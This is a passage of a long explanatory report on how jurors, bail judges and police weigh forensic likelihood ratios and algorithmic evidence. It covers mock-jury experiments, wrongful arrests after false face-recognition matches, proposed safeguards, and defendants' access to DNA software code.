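FRStat is a program that calculates likelihood ratios for fingerprint comparisons. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, describe a 2018 experiment by Brandon Garrett and two colleagues in which mock jurors received FRStat ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000. The size of the ratio did not significantly change how likely they thought it was that the defendant had left the prints. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, raising the ratio from 10 to 100,000 should raise that probability from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

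The psychologist Kristy Martire found something similar. Her mock jurors saw ratios of 450 and 495,000 as similarly incriminating, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, the American association of science writers. This is partly excusable, because laboratories make mistakes. With the 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match used earlier, a reported ratio of 450 is worth about 310, and one of 495,000 about 1,000. Few jurors will have done this sum, but it brings the two figures much closer together. It doesn't excuse treating 10 and 100,000 alike, since those would still be about 100 times apart.

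The way a number is expressed also affects how people judge evidence. Rogers and Vanderplas cite a 2001 study in which people were more likely to believe that a suspect was the source of some DNA when they read a probability than when they read the same figure as a frequency, such as one person in 1,000. Asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, 61 per cent of those given a frequency answered correctly, compared with 42 per cent of those given a probability.

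A more realistic experiment found little sign that jurors overvalue such figures. In *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), people who had answered a real jury summons watched videotaped testimony about mitochondrial DNA, a type of DNA that many people can share. The prosecution said the test would exclude 99.98 per cent of people, which still leaves about 100 possible sources in a city of 500,000. Some jurors committed the classic fallacies, but more mistakes favoured the defence than the prosecution.

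### "Weak or limited" evidence

British professional standards let forensic scientists express a likelihood ratio in words instead of figures. In the scale that Martire tested, a ratio of 4.5 became "weak or limited" evidence, though it should move a juror who starts at 50 per cent up to 82 per cent. Jurors who saw the figure raised their estimate of guilt slightly, which was the right direction, but more than half of those who read the words lowered theirs. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, had earlier studied this weak evidence effect in two experiments with students and online workers.

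*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) attributes the effect to the way people interpret a speaker who is trying to persuade them. A prosecutor would normally use the best argument available, so it is reasonable to take a weak one as a sign that there is nothing better. It is a mistake to draw the same conclusion from a forensic scientist's weak result, because the scientist should report whatever the test shows and knows nothing about the other witnesses.

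*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* compares the standard phrases for describing the strength of evidence with the measured strength of face comparisons, and finds that the likelihood ratios are modest for such phrases. The article suggests that the scales of phrases were influenced by the enormous ratios that DNA produces. Examiners who keep the phrases will exaggerate, but if they switch to words like "limited", some jurors may treat evidence against a defendant as evidence in his favour. Giving a figure avoids that misreading, though jurors may then pay little attention to its size.

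*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (2025), a review of the research, treats the question in its title as open. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, point out that most experiments used written testimony and did not explain likelihood ratios to participants, whereas real jurors usually hear a witness who can explain them. Jurors in court may therefore understand likelihood ratios somewhat better than the participants did.

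### A match by any other name

American judges have tried to make firearms examiners more cautious by restricting the words they may use. In *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) tested whether this works, using the shop robbery case that other researchers later gave to GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 1,420 people each read one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion about the defendant's gun. According to CSAFE, the research centre that published a summary, a match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result. Hedging the match with a phrase such as "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" made no difference.

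Only the weakest wording reduced the testimony's effect on verdicts. When the examiner said that the gun "cannot be excluded", the rate of guilty verdicts doubled instead of tripling. Doubling is still a large effect for a phrase that could be equally true of many other guns of the same model. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about a newer restriction, which allows examiners to say only that the marks are consistent with the gun.

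The second firearms experiment, with 1,260 people, added a cross-examination of the expert for some participants, but this didn't reliably reduce guilty verdicts. In Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, jurors learned how well the examiner had scored in proficiency tests, and cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the scores were poor. Jurors may respond more to a specific reason to distrust an examiner than to general doubts about a method.

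Telling jurors a method's error rate does not always affect their verdicts. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people written testimony about either a fingerprint comparison or a new voice comparison technique. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher with the fingerprint. Information about error rates reduced guilty votes for fingerprints but not for voices, probably because jurors already distrusted the voice technique. A program's error rate is therefore unlikely to change many verdicts if jurors are already sceptical of the program. Stating the error rate is most useful for methods that jurors assume are infallible.

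### An examiner with an algorithm

Rogers and Vanderplas tested whether software makes a match more convincing. They gave 569 American adults versions of the same robbery case. Some read testimony from a firearms examiner alone. Others also read that a program had compared the bullets and that its result supported the examiner's conclusion, along with testimony from an expert who had helped develop the program. The program's score, from 0 to 1, was 0.989 for a match, 0.34 for an inconclusive result and 0.034 when the examiner ruled the gun out.

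| Examiner's conclusion | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Bullets came from the same gun | 112 of 182 (62%) |
| Inconclusive | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| Gun ruled out | 10 of 196 (5%) |

People's judgments depended almost entirely on the examiner's conclusion. Adding the algorithm had little effect on how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty, and no detectable effect on how reliable or credible they found the evidence. They also didn't seem to mistake the score for a probability of guilt, which had been one of the researchers' worries.

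This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that algorithms dazzle jurors. About 89 per cent of participants put the examiner's own comparison in one of the top two categories for reliability, so the algorithm had little room to raise their opinion. The program also always agreed with the examiner, so participants never had to choose between them, and none were given a program's result without an examiner.

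People who read about a match but voted to acquit estimated, on average, a 76 per cent chance that the gun had fired the bullet and only a 60 per cent chance that the defendant had committed the crime. These jurors understood that evidence about an object doesn't settle who used it. A jury might likewise accept that the blood on the window frame is Cole's and still take his story about the repair seriously.

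Few studies have directly tested how jurors respond to face-search evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a student project in Texas, proposed comparing it with eyewitness and physical evidence. The closest completed experiment is on warrants. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law and asked them to imagine being a judge. Police wanted to search a robbery suspect's home based on an identification made with 75 per cent confidence. Support for the warrant was about 5 per cent higher when the identification came from a face recognition program than when it came from an anonymous informant, and almost the same as when it came from an eyewitness.

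The participants treated the program like an ordinary witness, though a real face search gives a similarity score, not a probability. The experiment shows how lawyers and police respond to a probability they believe, but not whether they would notice that a similarity score isn't a probability.

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, ran two experiments in Japan, each with more than 1,700 people. Participants chose between prison and a suspended sentence for a murderer whose guilt was already settled. An experienced judge recommended one sentence and an AI recommended the other. Whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no significant difference to their choices, but they were much more lenient towards a woman who had killed her abusive husband than towards one who had killed her sick husband because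 she was tired of caring for him. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that any effect of the recommendation's source was negligible in the first experiment, but that the second was inconclusive.

### When the AI contradicts the witnesses

In most of these experiments the software was right, or there was no right answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the software is wrong. The study gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. Half the participants gave their own rating (high, medium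 or low) before they saw the AI's, and half after.

In the third case, 66 per cent of people who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. But only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong answer when asked to confirm or change it. Another 67 chose "medium", which matched neither the witnesses' accounts nor the AI's answer.

Judging before they saw the AI's answer didn't protect people for long. Once they had seen it and could revise their own, the share who agreed with the witnesses fell from 66 to 43 per cent, which was not significantly higher than the other group's 34 per cent. A court that heard the software evidence last might therefore gain little, because jurors can still change their minds before they vote.

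The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with the probability of guilt rated from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who had seen its answer gave an average of 28, against 18 for those who judged before seeing it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI was wrong, the averages were 71 and 80. A correct AI answer made no significant difference, but the witness statements were so clear that it had little to add. In a harder case, a correct answer might help more and a wrong one might mislead more.

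A shift from 18 to 28 wouldn't cause many wrongful convictions, because both figures are far below any plausible threshold for conviction, but a shift from 85 to 95 might. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the human decide, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party review any disagreement.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

Kennedy and colleagues also tested how professionals use advice about reoffending. Respondents read short profiles of defendants, based on real Florida records, and estimated each defendant's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then received advice from a survey of people like themselves, an experienced judge or an algorithm, and could change their estimate. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6 per cent more weight than the judge's. One respondent wrote that algorithms weren't very reliable about human behaviour, then changed the estimate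 to match the algorithm's exactly. Most respondents still relied mainly on their own judgement.

Only about 3 per cent of this sample were judges, and the participants' answers sent nobody to jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with judges ruling on real cases. They decided whether an arrested person could go home on a signed promise to return to court or had to put up cash bail, not whether the person was guilty.

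A program scored each person on age and nine facts about their criminal record, and recommended one of two options. Between 2017 and 2019, an odd or even digit in the case number determined whether the judge saw the result. The researchers could therefore compare 948 cases in which judges saw the recommendation with 943 in which the program made one that judges didn't see.

| | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
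|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Program advised cash, judge allowed a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Program advised a signature, judge required cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Released on a signature, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Seeing the program's recommendation moved judges slightly towards it, sometimes to cash bail and sometimes to a signature bond, and these shifts cancelled out overall. When the program advised cash bail, judges who saw the advice still allowed a signature bond in nearly half of the cases. Imai and colleagues found no sign that seeing the recommendation improved the judges' decisions. They also estimated that the program alone would have done worse than the judges, requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it, particularly people who weren't white.

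Judges agreed with the program 70 per cent of the time without seeing its advice, as the first column shows, so a high agreement rate isn't enough to show deference. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree in only 3.2 per cent of cases with a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. This may well be over-reliance, but without a comparison group of officials who don't see the ratings, nobody can tell how often the Catalan officials would have reached the same answer alone.

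The trial's findings about bail apply only partly to decisions about guilt. The bail judges had other information, such as the police account of the arrest and what the defence lawyer said about the person's job and family. A judge who tries a case without a jury also has other evidence, and may be equally willing to overrule a program. But a bail score predicts behaviour from a person's record, while a DNA ratio or a face match concerns what happened at the scene, and the judge has no professional experience to weigh against it. Judges at bail hearings also see many recommendations and can form a view of how good they are, whereas a juror will probably see only one.

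### Dazzled or indifferent?

These results don't fit either of the lawyers' fears well. If software dazzled people, the bullet-matching algorithm should have raised the estimates of guilt, and the Dane County judges should have followed the program much more often. If people ignored forensic evidence, a match wouldn't have tripled the rate of guilty verdicts. Mock jurors seem to notice whether the expert reports a match but pay much less attention to its strength. That is dangerous for a defendant when the ratio is only 10, and it also means that jurors may undervalue a very strong ratio, including one that favours the defence.

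### What happens in the jury room

Nearly all these participants decided alone after reading for a few minutes, and a real jury would hear far more evidence than a single expert comparison. Inattention is also a problem. In the first Japanese experiment, the researchers excluded 948 of the 1,735 participants for getting at least one simple question about the story wrong.

Deliberation could make a small effect larger. Suppose each jury of 12 adopted the view most of its members held at the start, and acquitted if evenly split. If half of all individuals would convict, about 39 per cent of juries would. If 62 per cent of individuals would convict, 72 per cent of juries would. The 12-percentage-point difference in individuals' conviction rates becomes a 33-point difference in juries' rates. Real juries don't follow this rule exactly. Rogers and Vanderplas cite experiments from the 1980s in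 which jurors who favoured acquittal had more influence in deliberation than those who favoured conviction, which would work against this increase.

Discussion can also introduce errors. In one of the studies that Xie reanalysed, 275 people discussed a sexual assault trial with two computer-controlled jurors, who brought up false details. Participants often remembered the false details that helped the prosecution as part of the trial, although the effect on their view of the case was less clear. A juror who misstated a likelihood ratio as the probability of guilt might mislead other jurors in the same way.

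Twelve jurors are more likely than one to include someone who understands the evidence. If one juror in five could interpret a likelihood ratio correctly, 93 per cent of juries would have at least one member who could. But experiments on people who decide alone can't show whether the other jurors would listen to that member or to a more confident juror who was wrong.

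## How have false matches become arrests, and what would have stopped them?

Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, before the case against her collapsed without reaching a jury. Much of the detail comes from the lawsuit she filed in September 2026 against the city of Fargo. The city denies her allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

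### A photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator with the police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search, which returned a picture from Lipps's social media. Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that the West Fargo police use Clearview AI, a program that searches photographs gathered from the internet. That would explain why the search included a photograph of a woman in Tennessee.

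Lipps alleges that the probe was the photograph on the fake card, not a picture from a bank camera. Because a forger can put anyone's face on a card, even a correct match would only have identified the woman in the photograph. Police would still have had to show that she was the woman at the counter.

West Fargo passed the name to Fargo, where a detective compared the bank video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photograph and decided that she was a suspect. Detective Lucas Heck then asked for an arrest warrant. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't match the description of the woman in the video, and that he didn't disclose that the search had used the fake card or that its result was only a lead. She also alleges that the West Fargo police thought the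 result too weak to support charges, and that Fargo had no policy or training on face search.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She faced eight felony charges, the most serious carrying up to ten years in prison. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. During that time, the authorities there also dealt with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter, so the face search may not account for all 108 days. She then went to a jail in North Dakota, where she couldn't pay the $100,000 bond.

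Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The case ended on Christmas Eve, and she walked out with four cents and no winter coat. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

Police could have asked for those records in July. Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that an email shows six Fargo detectives heard about the arrest that month, nearly five months before the department says it knew. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told the television network A&E that police also had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA. If so, a laboratory could have compared them with Lipps's within days.

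The Fargo police at first denied wrongdoing. In March 2026 the chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted to "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the tool. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps is suing for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city had asked the judge to dismiss the suit permanently.

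### Robert Williams and Robert Dillon

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over the theft of designer watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. A face search had flagged his driving licence photograph as a likely match for the thief on the shop's video. Police put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked it out. The contractor was therefore comparing the same video and photograph that the software had already compared.

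Robert Dillon's case is newer and still in court. The ACLU, which represents him, gives his account in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's video on a screen. In the photographs the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, which Dillon's lawyers believe used these photographs. The sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

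The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, allegedly phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon told him he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man. Another officer later showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, including Dillon's. She wrongly picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy during the incident, but she had also said the man was a regular customer, so she should have known his face well.

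O'Connell's warrant application included the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice. Dillon alleges it left out the phone call, the distance to his home, the manager's remark about a regular customer, and a number plate camera check that found neither of his vehicles in the county around that date. The plate check is weak evidence, since cameras miss cars and people can travel in someone else's. The remark is much stronger, because a man who lives 300 miles away can hardly be a regular.

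Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC News they couldn't comment. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's shared face database, said that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear.

### At least 16 people

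*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026) names the 14 people the ACLU's lawyers then knew had been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false face match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) puts the count at 15 by June. The total is at least 16, because the ACLU's list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2024. A judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead in November, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ACLU campaigns against police face search, but other people can check its cases because it publishes the names.

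The true number must be higher, partly because cases take so long to become public. For 12 of the known cases, Dillon's complaint gives the month of the arrest and the month it became public. The median gap is between nine and ten months, and the longest is nearly five years. Most mistaken arrests from 2026 have probably not become public yet.

Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list, who has not been publicly identified, ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". A defendant can't challenge a search she doesn't know about, and Yu and Wessler accuse the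 Maryland police of hiding this one from the court that issued the warrants.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) covers a man, called Nick in the article, whose case a judge ordered expunged, meaning erased from the public record. Expungement helps the person concerned but makes such cases harder to count.

The known cases are also the easiest to disprove. At least five of the 16 people lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Cole lives six streets from the burgled house, and if he was asleep at home alone at ten past two, he has no bank record to show a court. Someone like him might plead guilty, or a jury might convict him, and he would never appear on the list.

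The count doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many face searches American police have run or how many correct arrests followed.

### Where the cases go wrong

An arrest based on a false match usually starts with a poor or indirect picture, such as a photograph of a screen or the portrait on a forged card. The program returns a list of lookalikes, and an officer or analyst passes one name along. Dillon's lawyers say there is no sign that O'Connell asked how many other candidates there were or how they had scored.

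A witness or an officer then confirms the resemblance. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the person out of a photo line-up. In others, including those of Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, an officer compared the pictures. Neither is an independent check, for the same reason that the neighbour's identification of Cole added little after the face search. A line-up can also make a false identification more likely, because police choose the other photographs, known as fillers, to look like the suspect, so the fillers tend to resemble the culprit less than the suspect does.

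By this stage the file appears to hold two pieces of evidence, and the officer stops looking for reasons to doubt them. Yu and Wessler list some of what police ignored or didn't wait for:

| Person | Police force | What pointed to somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint results were still to come |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | He had tattoos covering his arms |
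| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | Her social media posts came from Oklahoma, and one fraudulent cheque carried another name |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

Finally, a judge signs a warrant based on an application that leaves out the weak points in the evidence. The judge can't see what is missing, and the suspect isn't there to point it out.

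The ACLU's account comes from the plaintiffs' side and covers only wrongful arrests. Police must sometimes have followed the same steps and caught the right person. The steps are still bad practice, because following them would not show an officer whether the suspect was the right person.

A warning doesn't stop a false match from leading to an arrest. Jacksonville Beach's written policy, in force since April 2022, already described face search results as "strictly investigative leads", but it didn't set out what an officer must do to confirm a lead before seeking a warrant. In the laboratory, too, people followed labels that researchers had told them to ignore. More useful safeguards change what officers see, or what they must have before they can act.

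### Describing the culprit first

A person who makes her own judgement before seeing the program's answer can't copy it. An officer running a face search has no candidates to compare until the list appears, but she can first write down what the probe image shows, including rough age, build, hairline, tattoos, scars, and anything that would rule a person out. If the image is too poor to show these details, she can record that, and it is a good reason not to search with it.

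Writing a description before seeing the software's match takes a few minutes. A note of the build and any tattoos of the woman in the bank video might have made the Fargo detective hesitate, if Lipps is right that her own were different. In the Spanish experiment with imaginary cases, judging first lost most of its benefit once people could revise their answers, so the officer should keep the original description and explain any departure from it. For police face searches, the support for this safeguard is argument rather than experiment.

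### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

Some fingerprint examiners want software to remove the score and shuffle the candidates, as Stewart and Kukucka note. The two changes have different merits.

The force loses almost nothing by hiding the scores, because it can still use a threshold to drop weak candidates before anybody sees the list. Without a number on the screen, nobody in Jacksonville could have written "93% match", which a judge could easily take for a 93 per cent chance that Dillon was the man. The experimental support for hiding scores is modest, since random scores didn't change whom volunteers chose. The stronger argument is that a score can be misread once someone copies it into an email or a warrant application.

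Shuffling discards useful information, because a good program usually puts the culprit first if he is in the gallery. In a shuffled list he may be in 18th place, where examiners spend less time. Examiners therefore have to give every face equal attention, which is slow with a list of 20 and impractical with 200, so a force that shuffles should keep its lists short. The fingerprint experiments don't show that shuffling reduces false identifications.

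### Showing the facts in a fixed order

Linear sequential unmasking fixes the order in which an examiner receives information. She first studies the trace by itself and records what she sees. Then she looks at the suspect's print or face. She learns about the rest of the case last, and only if she needs to know it. She may change her first notes, but the change stays on the record.

The Mayfield fingerprint case shows the problem this solves. The Justice Department's inspector general found that Mayfield's print led the FBI's examiners to see features in the Madrid mark that weren't really there.

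In a face search, the officer would compare the candidates with the probe image before seeing their names, addresses or convictions. Otherwise a criminal record can sway the choice, as it did with Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers. A detective eventually needs the record and the address, and needs to know whether the candidate was in prison on the night of the crime. She should get this information after writing down how strong the likeness is, so that she doesn't count the address twice.

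A laboratory needs a second member of staff to withhold case information from the examiner, and a small police force may not have one to spare. Software could do this much more cheaply by hiding the details until the user has entered a conclusion. Good experiments show that irrelevant information biases examiners, but the case for hiding it in police face searches rests mainly on argument.

### A second examiner who doesn't know the first answer

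The FBI had a second opinion on Mayfield's print, but the examiner who gave it knew that a colleague had already declared a match. In a blind second examination, the second examiner is not told the first one's conclusion. She also has to receive some comparisons that the first examiner rejected, or she will guess that anything she is sent is a match.

How much a second, blind examiner helps depends on whether the two examiners make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that examiners wrongly accept 10 per cent of innocent lookalikes. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both accept only 1 per cent, so the blind check would cut errors by nine tenths. But suppose one lookalike in five is so close that half of all examiners accept it, while nobody accepts the others. Each examiner still wrongly accepts 10 per cent on average, but two examiners would both accept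 5 per cent (one fifth of a quarter), so the check would only halve the errors.

The check also misses some culprits. If each examiner recognises the right man 90 per cent of the time and both must agree, they identify him about 81 per cent of the time. The check also roughly doubles the work, so it makes most sense just before an arrest, when only one name is left. The experiments on pooled judgements offer some indirect support, but they didn't test blind checks on police searches.

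### Planting innocent faces

A police force could add to each list a few photographs of people who can't have committed the crime, such as volunteers in another country who look like the person in the probe image. If an officer picked one, the system would alert her at once and record the mistake. Airports do something similar when they show security staff computer-made images of weapons in passengers' bags.

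The force would then learn how often its officers choose innocent people, which almost no police force knows today. Suppose half the faces on every list are planted, and officers choose a planted face in 8 of every 100 searches. If the planted faces look as much like the culprit as the innocent people from the real database do, officers are probably choosing one of those innocent people in about 8 of every 100 searches too.

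Planting lookalikes requires a supply of convincing ones and makes the lists longer. Someone could also copy a planted name into a file before the system reveals that it was planted. For face searches this is so far a proposal, and its value would depend on how good the lookalikes were.

### Requiring other evidence

Wessler advises treating a match like an anonymous tip, which officers would try to confirm or disprove before acting. It matters which evidence they use to do this. In the earlier example of a gallery of a million people, an average hit had a 26 per cent chance of being right. The table adds one more item of evidence to such a hit, using illustrative likelihood ratios.

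| Added to the hit | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the hit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 26% |
| An officer thinks the faces look alike | 1.2 | 30% |
| A witness chooses him from a line-up built on the search | 2 | 42% |
| Phone records put him near the scene | 20 | 88% |

The phone records add much more than the officer's opinion, because the program didn't use them and she would say the same of most lookalikes. A force that asks only for "additional evidence" will often get one of the weaker kinds, since those are the quickest to collect.

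Corroboration has to include results that help the suspect. O'Connell requested a check of number plate cameras, but Dillon alleges that O'Connell did not disclose the result. The rule should also cover how the officer found the evidence, because a long list of lookalikes will often include someone who happens to have a link to the street.

This safeguard takes detectives' time, and some guilty people will escape because the only evidence against them is a face. The support for it comes from case histories, not from a trial of the rule. Bank records cleared Lipps, geotagged posts placed Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma, and neither took advanced forensic work. A rule requiring officers to look for such evidence before an arrest would probably have spared both women. This safeguard has a better chance than any other of stopping a mistake, whatever its cause, because it doesn't depend on anyone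 identifying the face correctly.

### No line-up on a search result alone

Police can also keep a person matched by face search out of a line-up until other evidence links them to the crime. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted by a face search.

Waiting for other evidence is simpler than keeping the line-up and choosing better fillers. Police could take the fillers from the same candidate list, so that everyone in the line-up resembled the culprit about equally, but the witness might then pick another real suspect, or another innocent stranger whom police would feel obliged to investigate. Line-ups work because the fillers are known to be innocent, which lets police recognise some mistakes.

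Waiting for other evidence before holding a line-up does the most harm in street robbery cases, where the victim's memory may be the only evidence apart from the video, and it fades while detectives look for more. Although some police will see the delay as wasting a good witness, that witness can add very little once the program has chosen the suspect, and a confident mistake in a line-up is hard to undo later.

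### Logging every search

Fargo adopted a written policy on 25 March 2026, three months after Lipps left jail. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) requires officers to record each search, who carried it out, how many leads it produced and what else they used to confirm a person's identity. A commander reviews the searches and case outcomes every month. A supervisor must approve each request and review the case again before it reaches a prosecutor.

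A log makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. It would show who ran the search in Kimberlee Williams's case, and a police force could use it to count the leads that led nowhere. Keeping a log takes little paperwork compared with an arrest. The policy is too new to show results.

The policy has two gaps. First, officers must mention the search in their own reports, but the policy doesn't expressly tell them to disclose its weaknesses to the judge who signs the warrant. Second, it bars officers from asking other police departments or private companies to run searches, which would have ruled out the West Fargo route, but names that outsiders send unasked are harder to control. Kimberlee Williams's name came from a bank. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's own system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno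 PD reliance*). The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* (2026) asks Maryland forces to stop relying on outside searches altogether. That would prevent arrests based on such matches, but police would also ignore some correct tips from banks and shops.

### The Detroit rules

The June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit made several of these ideas binding on Detroit police. They may not arrest anyone based on a face search result alone, or seek a warrant based only on a search result and a line-up. They may hold a line-up only if independent evidence connects the person with the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the weaknesses of face recognition and to review cases since 2017 in which it had helped to obtain a warrant. Indiana has since written a similar limit on warrants into state law.

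Under these rules, police could not have arrested Williams, because they had only the match and the contractor's choice. The rules would also have stopped Dillon's case before the line-up, since only the match tied him to Jacksonville Beach.

It is less certain that they would have prevented Lipps's arrest. Her account includes no line-up, only a detective who compared photographs and thought they showed the same woman. If a department treats that opinion as extra evidence, the arrest no longer rests on the search result alone. The ACLU's proposal for Maryland would ban arrests based only on a search result followed by any human identification, whether by a witness or an officer. That is the better rule, because an officer comparing two photographs is in much the same position as Williams's contractor.

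The ACLU's list includes no Detroit cases after 2023, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the settlement works. The city had three known wrongful arrests in the five and a half years before the settlement. At that rate, a gap as long as the one since would happen by chance about one time in four. Detroit's police have also been running far fewer searches, which by itself would mean fewer mistakes.

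## Can a defendant test the software?

Rules like Detroit's protect people before an arrest. Once prosecutors have charged someone, the defence usually has to show that a program was wrong, despite knowing less about it than anyone else in the case. Suppose prosecutors charge Cole, and his solicitor doubts both the face search and the laboratory's likelihood ratio.

### What Cole's solicitor would ask for

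To test the software, a defendant first has to know that police used it. The case papers may leave it out and mention only a witness, such as a neighbour who picked the defendant out of a line-up.

If she finds out, she needs the probe image, any edited copies, the threshold and the full candidate list with its scores. The list would show that the program gave another man a higher similarity score than Cole. Police may not have kept it, or may refuse to hand it over because it names innocent people, though a court can limit who sees the names. She also needs error rates for blurred pictures and for a gallery as large as the one police searched. Often nobody has measured these rates, and the Home Office would not even tell journalists which threshold police use.

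To test the DNA result, a defendant needs the laboratory's raw data, its settings and the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Another expert could then run the program again under other reasonable assumptions. In the California drug case, changing one threshold multiplied STRmix's ratio by about nine million. The expert wouldn't need the source code (the instructions the programmers wrote) but would need a licence, and the company that owns the program decides who gets one.

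A defendant who cannot afford an expert to review the software has to ask for funding, from the Legal Aid Agency in England or usually from a judge in the United States, and may get less than a proper review costs.

### Cybergenetics and its trade secret

In the United States, the most heated arguments have been about source code. Cybergenetics treats the code of TrueAllele, its DNA program, as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Courts often let a company withhold such information unless the other side shows a need for it.

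A California trial judge excluded the TrueAllele result in the case of Martell Chubbs, who was accused of a 1977 murder, because the program's maker, Cybergenetics, would not hand over the code. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, holding that Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code to test the program. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that rested partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen its code.

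A New Jersey appeal court decided the other way in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of taking part in a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and used TrueAllele to link him to a gun and a ski mask. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision, provided the expert took only handwritten notes and accepted liability of $1 million if anything leaked. It also said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to review at ten lines an hour.

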